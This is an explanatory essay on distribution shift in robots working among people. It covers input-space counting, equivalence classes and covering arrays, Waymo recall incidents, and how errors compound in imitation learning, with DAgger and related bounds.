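# Distribution shift in physical environments: why the inputs that change a robot's behaviour cannot all be listed

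## What would it mean to list every input that changes a robot's behaviour?

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which engineers train and test a machine and those in which people use it. The problem has grown as robots leave the factory. Inside a factory cell, engineers keep people out, and an emergency stop ends most incidents. In a home, a restaurant or a public square, people and robots share the space and touch one another, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can eliminate accidents there completely. The makers of these robots would like to know beforehand every input that will make them behave unexpectedly, as is possible for some machines.

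### A machine with a complete list

In *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023) designed a controller for a lift that serves two floors. The controller's only inputs are two call buttons, and it decides where the car goes and when the doors open. The lift must follow four rules. Every call eventually brings the car to that floor with its doors open. The car is always at exactly one floor, never changes floors with the doors open, and starts at floor 0. The designers also assume that a pressed button stays pressed until the car has served the floor.

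The table gives one controller that obeys these rules. Its extra input is a door sensor like the one in the lift requirements of *A Family of Simulation Criteria to Guide DEVS Models Validation* (2014), where the doors must not close while someone or something is crossing the doorway. The four middle columns apply when the doorway is clear.

| Lift now | No button | Button 0 | Button 1 | Both buttons | Doorway blocked, any buttons |
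|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 0, doors closed | Stay | Open doors | Go to floor 1, open doors | Go to floor 1, open doors | Same as when clear |
| Floor 0, doors open | Close doors | Keep doors open | Close doors | Close doors | Keep doors open |
| Floor 1, doors closed | Stay | Go to floor 0, open doors | Open doors | Go to floor 0, open doors | Same as when clear |
| Floor 1, doors open | Close doors | Close doors | Keep doors open | Close doors | Keep doors open |

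The lift can be in four conditions, and its two buttons and one sensor have eight combinations, so the table covers all 32 possible cases. A person can check each case against the rules by hand. The only failure they would find is that a passenger on the other floor waits forever if the doorway stays blocked permanently.

Larger lifts soon have too many states to list by hand. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2019), in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking*, studied lifts with 3 to 15 floors, using software that explores every state a formal model of the machine can enter. Their three-floor model has 15 input variables and about 12,000 states. With 15 floors, it has 75 input variables and about 1.8 × 10^16 states, too many to print as a table, but the hand-written description of the lift grew only from 58 lines to 214. Their controller also has a flaw that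 a maker would want on the list. When the car is at floor 2 and passengers keep calling it to floors 1 and 3, it always goes up, so it may never reach floor 1.

### What a robot has instead of a table

A robot's counterpart to the table is its policy: the function, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot has sensed so far into its next action. An observation, written $o_t$, is everything the sensors deliver at moment $t$, such as camera images, range readings, joint positions and speech. In general the action depends on the whole history of observations:

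$$a_t = \pi(o_0, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Many policies output a probability for each possible action and then sample an action, so the same history can lead to different movements.

Much current research concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on these models and related systems. Engineers typically start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many of these models produce a short sequence of future actions at once, because the network may run only a few times a second while the arm needs commands tens of times a second. Part of each movement is therefore based on a slightly old observation.

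Most of these models also use only the current observation, so the formula becomes $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that have nothing to do with the correct action. But what the robot ought to do may still depend on what happened earlier. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. A household robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, the robot is asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, and its appearance does not reveal whether paint remains inside. The robot should use the cloth if the rinse was complete; otherwise, it should finish cleaning the cloth or find another.

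A behaviour-changing input is an observation, or a sequence of them, that makes the robot act in a materially different way from what its makers expect in that situation. The comparison is with the makers' expectations, not the robot's usual behaviour. A robot without memory that wipes the chair with the painted cloth is treating that cloth as it treats every folded cloth, but the interrupted rinse still belongs on the list because the makers would not expect the robot to wipe a chair with paint.

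A robot works in a closed loop, which means that its actions change what it observes next. Every movement of its arm alters what its camera shows, whereas a lift's passengers press buttons for their own reasons. The sequences that need listing therefore depend on the robot's policy, and engineers who retrain the policy to fix one entry may create others. Makers keep the list short mainly by defining an operating domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which they say the robot may work. Engineers of automated vehicles call this the operational design domain. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) says that the definitions often rely on simplifications because there are so many possible conditions.

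### Distribution shift, formally

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, define the shift for learned models in general. Training examples come from one joint probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs, here called $P$. The cases that the model meets in use come from another, $Q$. A shift occurs when $P \neq Q$. For a robot, the input is a history $h$ and the correct output is the right action $a^*$, so the training distribution splits into two factors:

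$$P(h, a^*) = P(h)\,P(a^* \mid h)$$

Either factor can change. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, engineers train a delivery drone's vision on daytime pictures and then fly it at night. The inputs change, so $P(h) \neq Q(h)$, but the right response to a tree is still to fly around it.

The folded cloth is a case where the right response changes. If every cloth that looked like this one was clean in training, then for a policy that receives only the current image $o$, the correct action for the same image is now different, and $P(a^* \mid o) \neq Q(a^* \mid o)$. If the policy also received a record of the interrupted rinse, the two cases would be different inputs. How a shift is classified therefore depends partly on what the policy can observe.

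The world's dynamics, the law $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ that links an action to the next observation, can also change. As a drone's motors wear out, the same command moves it differently, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a learned model of its motion can become dangerously inaccurate. Because of the closed loop, the altered motion also changes the histories the policy receives.

The condition $P \neq Q$ is weak. Engineers might train a car's vision system on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but the car probably meets only one kind of weather on any one trip, so the distributions differ even on an ordinary drive. The difference matters only if it changes what the robot does. A policy can also fail without any shift, on an input so rare that the training set barely contained it. A list of every shift would therefore include many harmless entries and still miss some dangerous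 inputs.

### Three kinds of list

The most literal version is a raw list, which writes out every observation and every sequence of observations separately. This is impossible even for a 15-floor lift, which has too many cases to print, and a single camera can deliver vastly more distinct images than the lift has cases. This alone shows little, because an engineer who asks for a list rarely means a raw one.

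Safety engineers list conditions, such as glare, a wet floor or a chair in the way. In driving, the standard ISO 21448 organises this work. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises its steps. Makers search systematically for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that expose them, then evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know. They must also show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring the vehicles in the field. These last two requirements would make little sense if the drafters had thought the search could be complete.

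Such lists are still useful. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the conditions of the operating domain with 21 driving behaviours to generate families of test scenarios, each with pass/fail criteria. For a household robot carrying a hot drink, Tsai and colleagues sort the possible changes by where they enter: the surroundings, the robot's state and history, its commands, faulty or compromised components, and physical disturbances such as a slippery floor. They add that a robot able to handle all their examples would still not be safe in every possible home. Whether a list of conditions must *always* stay incomplete is a harder question that needs argument, because there are far fewer conditions than images and a patient manufacturer might hope to list them all.

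The most ambitious version is a compact rule, a short description that picks out all the inputs that matter without naming them one by one. If $e(h)$ stands for the action the makers expect after history $h$, the rule has to describe the set

$$B = \{\,h : \pi(h) \text{ differs materially from } e(h)\,\}$$

The number of inputs does not by itself rule out such a list, because a huge input space can have a short description. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin's 214 lines, for example, describe 1.8 × 10^16 states. The policy's makers can also run the network on any input they choose. The difficulty starts with $e$. Even for the two-floor lift, the written rules did not capture everything the designers wanted. The first controller that Balachander and colleagues obtained from their software obeyed all four rules, but after serving floor 1 it returned to floor 0 with nobody calling. They had to add three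 short examples of good behaviour to stop the unnecessary trips.

A list of the inputs that change a robot's behaviour would leave out more in a home. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that must move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot could obey a rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher and still drag the pitcher off the table by the cord. To prevent this, whoever wrote the rule would have to anticipate cords, and also other things that could move the pitcher, such as a tablecloth.

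Compact descriptions work where the designer knows everything that matters. In *CROP*, Altmann, Ritz and colleagues (2023) trained software agents in a grid world of seven by nine cells, with five kinds of cell content. When they cut each observation down to what seemed relevant, such as the cells near the agent, the agents coped better with a changed layout. This method relied on hand-written knowledge of a very small world. For robots in open surroundings, Sinha and colleagues hold that engineers generally "cannot identify all aspects" of the environment that affect the reliability of learned components. This is a judgement by experienced roboticists, not a theorem, so the claim that no compact rule is possible also needs an argument, probably more than any other claim here.

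### The thesis

The thesis is that nobody can in practice list in advance every input that changes the behaviour of a robot working among people, whether the list is written as raw inputs, as conditions or as a compact rule.

Digital sensors have finite resolution, so a robot that runs for a limited time can receive only finitely many input sequences. Once someone fixes what the makers expect, the set $B$ exists mathematically. The thesis is that nobody can obtain it in practice. A maker could refute this by producing a written expectation for a robot in an ordinary home, together with a proof that the policy meets it outside a stated set of cases. Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety guarantees virtually unattainable for autonomous systems without restrictive assumptions. Such assumptions are sometimes reasonable, though. A complete list may be possible for a robot that works behind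 a fence with three known objects under constant light, so the thesis is stronger for robots in more open environments.

An incomplete list is still useful, since makers can train for a known hazard, test for it or exclude it from the operating domain. Robots can also be safe without a complete list. A light, slow machine may behave unexpectedly every day without hurting anyone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) assumes that variability is open-ended and presents monitors that detect impending failures without needing examples of failure for training.

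Critics of the thesis can reply that robots now generalise well enough that unlisted inputs do little harm, or that directed search can find the rare inputs that are harmful. They can also reply that a robot can be safe without a list, because software can monitor it and override any action that could lead to an unsafe state, whatever input prompted that action.

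## How many different inputs can a robot's sensors deliver, and does grouping them help?

A digital camera turns each image into a list of numbers, so it is possible to count every image it could ever deliver. In a colour image of a million pixels, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. At 8 bits per number the image holds 24 million bits, and the number of different images is

$$2^{24{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{7{,}200{,}000}$$

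The number of states in the model of the 15-floor lift has 17 digits. This number has more than seven million.

### The sensors of a home robot

1X's NEO, a humanoid robot for homes, has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that run at 90 frames a second. At 8 bits per colour, each pair of frames contains 425 million bits, so the cameras deliver 38 billion bits a second. There are about 10 to the power 11.5 billion possible one-second recordings.

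The other sensors add far fewer bits. NEO has four microphones, which at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample would add about a million bits a second, less than 0.003% of the camera data. But a shouted "stop" reaches the robot only through the microphones, so the number of bits a sensor delivers is a poor guide to its importance. NEO also has 75 joints, 44 of them in its hands. Even if each joint sensor could distinguish only ten positions, there would be $10^{75}$ combinations of joint positions, though in many of them the robot's limbs would collide. According to 1X's *NEO’s Hands*, the skin on the hands measures how hard an object presses, where it touches and how it pulls sideways, which lets the robot react when something starts to slip.

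A driverless taxi has more sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, six radars, several outside microphones and four lidar units, which measure distance with laser light (Waymo, 2024). The system's new camera sensor has a resolution of 17 megapixels (Waymo, 2026).

Engineers usually shrink the images before the policy receives them. Even an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1.6 million bits, which allows about $10^{473{,}000}$ different images. Shrinking groups inputs, because many large images become the same small one, but it can also remove details that the robot needs. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran object-recognition software on simulated kitchen images of this size, and the software could not separate a cabinet's three drawers from its body.

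### Noise and timing

The same scene practically never produces the same image twice. Light reaches a camera sensor in randomly varying amounts and the electronics add fluctuations of their own, so a pixel's reading changes slightly even when nothing in the room moves. Suppose that each of the three million numbers in a one-megapixel image had a 99.9% chance of repeating exactly in the next frame, independently of the others. The chance that the whole image repeats would be

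$$0.999^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-1300}$$

An input from somebody's kitchen would therefore never match any on a list of raw inputs recorded in a laboratory kitchen, even if the two kitchens were identical.

The sensors also take their measurements at different times. NEO's cameras take an image every 11 milliseconds, and 1X lists the hands' top speed as 8 metres a second, so a hand can travel about 9 centimetres between images. A policy that combines a new touch reading with the latest image may therefore receive contact data while the image shows the hand still short of the object. The delays between sensors can vary while the robot runs. If touch, sound and joint readings could each lag by a whole number of milliseconds from 0 to 10, each image could arrive with any of 1,331 combinations of lags.

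*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for simulated robot arms, includes this kind of fault. One test shifts the timestamps of one type of sensor data, or freezes that data while the rest keeps updating. Five policies succeeded in 91% to 98% of ordinary runs, and their success rates fell by 4 to 18 percentage points under this fault.

### Why the size of the number settles little

Almost all of the $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$ images look like television static, and no camera in a real room will ever deliver them. A more serious objection is that some machines with infinitely many inputs are still easy to analyse.

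Take a heating controller that supplies 100 watts for every degree by which a room is too cold. Temperature varies continuously, so the controller has endless possible inputs. An engineer could test it at every tenth of a degree from 10 to 30 degrees, which takes 201 tests. Every other temperature in that range lies within 0.05 degrees of a tested one, so the heating power there is within 5 watts of a measured value. The argument works because nearby inputs get nearby outputs. In general, it needs a known constant $L$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

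$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

Many neural networks also satisfy this condition for some $L$, but it helps much less with them. The controller has one input number, whereas the image has three million. Testing two values of each number in the image, in every combination, would take $2^{3{,}000{,}000}$ tests. An analyst can try to calculate $L$ from the network instead, but for large networks the result is usually so big that it allows almost any change in output. A deliberately chosen change to the input can sometimes flip a model's output even when it is too small for a person to notice.

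Ordinary noise seldom has such an effect, which is why a robot can complete the same task repeatedly. But in a closed loop, a small difference in action can grow. A gripper that closes one centimetre too far to the left may miss a handle or knock over a cup, changing what the robot observes from then on.

### When one test can stand for many inputs

Software testers handle large input spaces by dividing them into equivalence classes. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe these as sets of values for which testers assume that if the software works correctly on one, it works correctly on all of them.

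The assumption that a machine treats all inputs in a group alike is safe when the machine's design guarantees it. The door sensor of the two-floor lift sends a single bit. A suitcase, a child and a dog in the doorway all produce the same bit, so the controller cannot treat them differently, and one test covers all three. The assumption is reasonable when a programmer has written a rule such as "slow down if anyone is within two metres", because the tester knows where the boundary is and can try distances on both sides of it.

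A learned policy acquires such boundaries in training, and they need not match the categories that people use. Darwish and colleagues tested this with four policies that each succeeded on ten out of ten simulated kitchen tasks when given the original instructions. They then reworded each instruction in 13 ways that preserved the action, the objects and the outcome, and the policies' success rates fell to 48%, 81%, 88% and 92%. The objects stayed in the same places and the simulation was deterministic, so only the wording could explain the difference.

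A robot that copes with a severe disturbance will not necessarily cope with a milder one, though testers often hope it will. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested robots at three levels of severity and found many cases where the success rate was lower at a milder level than at a harsher one. When the testers added distracting objects, a robot model called GR00T N1.7 had a success rate of 72.0% at the lowest severity, 78.5% at the middle one and 81.5% at the highest. With changes in brightness, the rates were 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0%. Chance may explain the smaller differences.

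An engineer can still test many members of a class and estimate how often the policy fails on that class. The estimate is useful for judging risk, but it does not identify the members that cause failures, and a list of behaviour-changing inputs would have to include them.

### Forty-two conditions

If each class did behave uniformly, engineers could list conditions instead of images, as many researchers recommend. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, argue that pixels and raw sensor signals carry too little meaning for formal verification. They favour measuring how well tests cover objects, spatial relations, interactions, trajectories and environmental conditions.

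*LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides such a list, with 42 kinds of perturbation, or controlled change to a test scene. Twenty-two are in place before the robot starts, such as a moved camera, a similar object beside the target or a reworded instruction. The other 20 happen during the run, such as an obstacle in the arm's path or a command that repeats. The table treats each kind as either on or off and allows 20 seconds per run, the limit that Darwish and colleagues used.

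| Perturbations switched on | Number of cases | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 861 | 4.8 hours |
| Exactly three | 11,480 | 2.7 days |
| Any combination | $2^{42}$, about 4.4 trillion | 2.8 million years |

Some combinations are physically impossible, but the rest are still far too many for any test programme to cover. However, a manufacturer could test every pair and triple of conditions in under three days per task, which would be enough if failures never depended on more than three conditions at once.

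### Nine scenes that contain every pair

Test designers need far fewer scenes than one per pair of perturbations, because a single scene with many perturbations contains many pairs. A covering array is a set of tests that together contain every combination of settings for every group of $t$ factors. For $t = 2$ and on/off factors, each pair of factors must appear somewhere as off/off, off/on, on/off and on/on. Nine scenes are enough to do this for 42 factors.

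In the first of the nine scenes, every perturbation is off. Each perturbation is on in exactly five of the other eight scenes, and no two have the same five. This is possible because there are $\binom{8}{5} = 56$ ways to choose five scenes out of eight, and only 42 perturbations. Any two perturbations then appear in all four combinations of on and off. Both are off in the first scene. Both are on in at least one other scene, because two sets of five scenes out of eight must overlap. Each is also on in some scene where the other is off, because the two sets differ but have the same size.

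Eight scenes would be too few. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, with determining the exact limit. With $N$ tests, the largest number of on/off factors is

$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

This gives 35 factors for eight tests and 56 for nine. The equivalent formula in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) gives the same numbers. The number of tests grows logarithmically with the number of factors, so 1,000 factors would need only 14 tests.

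Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, found that failures in conventional software typically depend on only a few conditions, which makes covering arrays useful in practice. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In recalls of medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to determine the cause, and tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws. The most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same limit of six across thousands of failure reports.

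NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", while adding that they cannot guarantee to find every defect. For the 42 switches even six-way coverage is cheap. There are about 5.2 million groups of six factors, each with 64 settings, making 336 million settings in all. A random scene contains any particular one with probability 1/64. After 1,250 random scenes, the expected number still missing is

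$$336{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{1250} \approx 0.95$$

Since the average is below one, at least one set of 1,250 scenes misses none. A robot could run all 1,250 in seven hours. This is a strong objection to any argument based on the figure of 4.4 trillion.

Darwish and colleagues have used the method on robot policies. They combined phrases such as "put X on Y" with the objects in a kitchen scene, which gave 234 possible instructions. Pairwise design cut these to 90, of which 87 were new to the policies. People could reasonably expect a robot to carry out 24 of these, but none of the four policies completed any of them. In 43 of the 87 runs, one policy, OpenVLA, performed or attempted a task from its training instead of the one instructed.

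### What covering arrays need

The method works poorly when failures are common. Each of the eight disturbed scenes in the nine-scene array has about 26 perturbations switched on. A current policy would probably fail in all eight, and the engineers would learn almost nothing about which pair of perturbations was responsible. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, policies that succeeded at least 70% of the time with either a tighter opening or a recoloured object alone succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time with both. Engineers can avoid the problem by switching on fewer perturbations per scene, but this requires more scenes.

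Each factor must also have few settings. The 42 kinds of perturbation are not simply on or off, because a camera, for example, can move any distance in any direction. Kuhn and colleagues point out that covering every combination of $n$ factors with $v$ settings each takes at least $v^n$ tests. Six-way coverage with ten settings per factor therefore needs at least a million runs, or 231 days of robot time. Many simulators working in parallel could complete these runs, but ten settings may not be enough, since the results from *LIBERO-MOR* give little reason to assume that a policy behaves uniformly between settings.

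In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tried covering arrays directly on learned models. Their four models answer questions about photographs rather than control robots, but they belong to the same broad family as the networks that engineers use to build vision-language-action models. Wan and Wang degraded the photograph in five ways, such as blur, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 400 combinations, few enough to run them all for 1,500 questions. In one example, the answer stayed correct when the photograph was slightly blurred or when some letters in the question were misread, but the two changes together turned it from "Black" to "Brown".

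Two Qwen models passed some questions under each degradation alone, but failed 26% to 29% of these under some combination of two. Pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests found only 53% to 57% of the questions that failed this way. Running the 25 combinations that looked strongest found 65% to 68%, and running tests in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. Pairwise arrays did poorly because a failure could depend on the type and strength of both degradations, which makes four factors. Testing all four-way combinations, as NIST advises, would have caught every failure, but with only four factors that means running all 400 combinations.

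Covering arrays also rely on a test giving the same result each time, so that each combination needs only one run. When Wan and Wang reran their recorded failures, about 90% recurred. For a robot, sensor noise and policies that sample their actions add further variation. If a combination makes a robot fail one time in ten, a single run will probably miss the failure, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 29 runs. Many evaluations do not repeat runs. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model once on each of 10,030 variants of simulated tasks, and notes that this does not measure whether the result for any one variant is stable.

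Timing causes more trouble. Kuhn and colleagues restrict their conclusion to software that does not depend on complex sequences of events, and mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where such a sequence deadlocked critical processes. A robot's behaviour depends on sequences all the time. Three different events out of the 20 in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, each at one of ten moments, give

$$\binom{20}{3} \times 10^3 = 1{,}140{,}000$$

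cases, or 264 days of robot time. Five events give 1.55 billion cases and nearly a thousand years.

A covering array can also fit these cases into fewer runs. If every event has 11 settings (absent, or at one of the ten moments), somewhere between 1,331 and about 19,000 runs contain all the three-event cases. But a typical run would include about 18 events. A robot that drops the cup after the second event is no longer holding it when the third occurs, so the run does not test most of the cases it contains. Ten moments is also a coarse grouping. The simulated robots of Darwish and colleagues act ten times a second for 20 seconds, which gives 200 possible moments and 9.1 billion three-event cases.

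All of this depends on having a complete list of factors. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* deliberately leaves out changes in mass, friction and stiffness, so an unusually heavy pan or a greasy handle is not among its 42 kinds. Darwish and colleagues kept the positions of objects fixed to isolate the effect of language, and state that no finite set of tests can cover every instruction a robot will receive in use. Engineers could add 14 more on/off factors to the nine scenes without any more runs, but they would have to think of those factors themselves, because the array does not identify them.

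## Why do a robot's inputs drift away from those it was trained on?

Engineers train a robot on recordings made in particular rooms with particular hardware, and they test one version of its software. The rooms, hardware and software can all change once the robot is in use. People near the robot also change its inputs, and so does the robot itself, because its actions affect what it senses next.

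### New places, objects and weather

Sinha and colleagues treat every new home as a shift from the place where engineers developed the robot's policy, because clothes, pots and pans differ between households and countries. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, separates visual differences from structural ones. Blue cupboards instead of white ones are a visual difference, while a fridge door hinged on the other side is a structural one, and the robot has to pull its handle along a different arc. A robot may also fail to recognise a familiar object in an unusual place, such as a pan on the sofa, if its model has learned to recognise pans partly by the kitchen behind them.

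Familiar places also change. An open freeway lane can become a construction zone overnight. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, that its robotaxis could enter such zones and drive through them at speed, in some cases because the software failed to recognise the zone. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists nine additional collisions with certain types of barrier between February and December 2024.

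Weather can change the correct action without making the scene look very different. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. Slowing down is a sensible response to most water on a road, but the surface of a flood does not show how deep it is. After the event, Waymo in effect added flooded fast roads to its list of dangerous conditions. It restricted driving that same day at times and places with a higher risk of them, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

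### Sensors, motors and grippers

A robot's inputs also drift because its own body changes. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, a cup 60 centimetres away appears about one centimetre from its true position. Dust, scratches and ageing electronics alter the image more gradually. Engineers can correct much of this by recalibrating the sensors, if somebody notices the fault.

Wear in a gripper may not show in the robot's camera images. A 500-gram mug weighs 4.9 newtons. Two rubber pads with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can hold it if each presses with at least 3.1 newtons. If wear and grease halve the coefficient, each pad must press with 6.1 newtons. A policy that learned to squeeze with 4 newtons would now drop the mug, even though everything looked normal as the gripper approached.

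Motors weaken with use, and the load on them varies. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone carrying a large parcel, whose motion depends on each day's wind in ways that are hard to model beforehand.

### Software updates

An update can change a robot's behaviour while the world stays the same. Waymo's cars have features meant to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users were about to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the release some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out.

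The older software already had the features for priority vehicles, and they had not caused this behaviour there. After the update, they received different predictions from another part of the system, so the update had produced a distribution shift inside the car. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025, but the problem seems to have continued. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the regulator was examining whether the correction had been adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the work was complete.

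Retraining carries a similar risk. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that learns ten household tasks by maximising its average performance. Training may make it worse at sweeping if this improves its dishwasher loading enough to raise the average. Makers would therefore have to recheck a list of behaviour-changing inputs after every release.

### How one error leads to others

Many robots learn by imitation. An expert performs a task, and engineers train a policy to predict the expert's action from each observation. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. Its predictions were almost as accurate on new images from that person's driving as on the training images. But when the program drove, it left the road three or four times per lap, and more training data did not fix this.

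The person had stayed near the middle of the road, so the training data contained very few images from the edge. A small steering error moved the car off centre, where the images were less like the training data and another error was more likely. That error took the car still closer to the edge.

The cost of such a sequence can be calculated. Let $e$ be the probability of an error at each step while the robot is in familiar states, and let the task last $T$ steps. Assume the worst about recovery, namely that after its first error the robot gets every remaining step wrong. The first error comes at step $t$ if the robot gets $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^{t-1}e$. Counting that step, the run then contains $T-t+1$ errors. The expected number of errors is therefore

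$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(1-e)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1)$$

When $eT$ is much smaller than 1, the factor $(1-e)^{t-1}$ stays close to 1 and can be dropped. What remains is $e$ times the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $T$:

$$E \approx e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

Suppose a robot has an error rate of 0.0001 per step on a task of 1,000 steps, which lasts 100 seconds at ten actions a second. If every error stayed isolated, the robot would average $eT = 0.1$ errors per run. If it never recovers from its first error, it averages about 50 (48.4 without the approximation). About 90% of runs still contain no errors, and the others contain about 500 each on average, so an engineer who watches five runs will probably see nothing wrong.

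Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that imitation adds at most $T^2e$ errors per run on average, a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Here $e$ is now the policy's average error rate over the steps of the expert's runs. The bound holds because the chance of at least one error in a run is at most $Te$, and a run cannot contain more than $T$ errors. It is twice the estimate above because the risk may be concentrated at the start. For example, a policy that gets the first step wrong in 10% of runs, and would otherwise make no errors, also has an average rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps. If it never recovers, it makes 100 errors per run on average.

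Real robots often do recover from their mistakes. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can keep causing others. If the robot in the example gets back to familiar states after ten steps, the expected number of errors falls from about 50 to about 1, with the same error rate.

### Training on the robot's own mistakes

To teach a policy to recover, engineers need examples of recovery, which a skilled expert seldom provides because a skilled expert seldom goes wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

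1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot. For every state the robot reaches, the expert gives the action that would have been right there. The engineers record this action, but the robot does not carry it out.
3. The engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train the next policy.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

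The training data now include the edge of the road, with the expert's advice on how to get back. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, one of the policies has an expected extra cost of at most about $uTe$ plus a constant. Here $e$ is the best available policy's error rate on the states collected in all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. As long as $u$ stays small, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. In the driving game, DAgger quickly reduced failures from three or four per lap to almost none, with the same number of examples from the expert.

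The method requires an expert to supply the correct action for the states that the robot reaches, a thousand of them for each run in the example, and the number of rounds in the proof grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The robot also has to get into trouble before the expert can show it how to recover, which is harmless in a video game but can cause serious damage with a car. Some errors, such as dropping and breaking a glass, allow no recovery, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

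Ross and colleagues say that DAgger builds up the set of inputs the policy is likely to encounter. That set is close to the list a robot's maker would want, but it covers only the places and conditions of the training runs.

### Is the growth inevitable?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that errors need not grow quadratically with task length when a policy learns by imitation without further help from the expert. They consider a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. If a candidate matches the expert at every step of $n$ complete demonstrations, then very probably its chance of any mismatch in a new run is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. This limit does not depend on the length of the task, and a run of $T$ steps can contain at most $T$ errors, so the expected total grows at most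 in proportion to $T$. The formula $eT^2/2$ remains correct, but the error rate $e$ falls as tasks get longer. This requires the policy to apply the same rule at every step, so that each step of a demonstration helps it learn the others.

The argument depends on matching the expert exactly. A program can do this when it chooses between "left" and "right", but a robot arm's movements are continuous, so a learned policy will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small deviations can grow exponentially. It constructs tasks of $T$ steps in which the error in use is at least about $1.05^T$ times the error that training can achieve, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten actions a second, this factor is about 130.

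The growth occurs even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, like a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the robot is in. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any simple policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the systems. In a simulation of such a task, policies that did nothing or moved at random eventually did better than every policy trained on the expert.

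These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with task length when they trained a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions are also continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid exponential growth. Their result for stable systems covers smooth policies that use only the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It does not cover policies that output several actions at once, and simple imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the system is unstable by itself, however, no method that learns only from an expert's ordinary runs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

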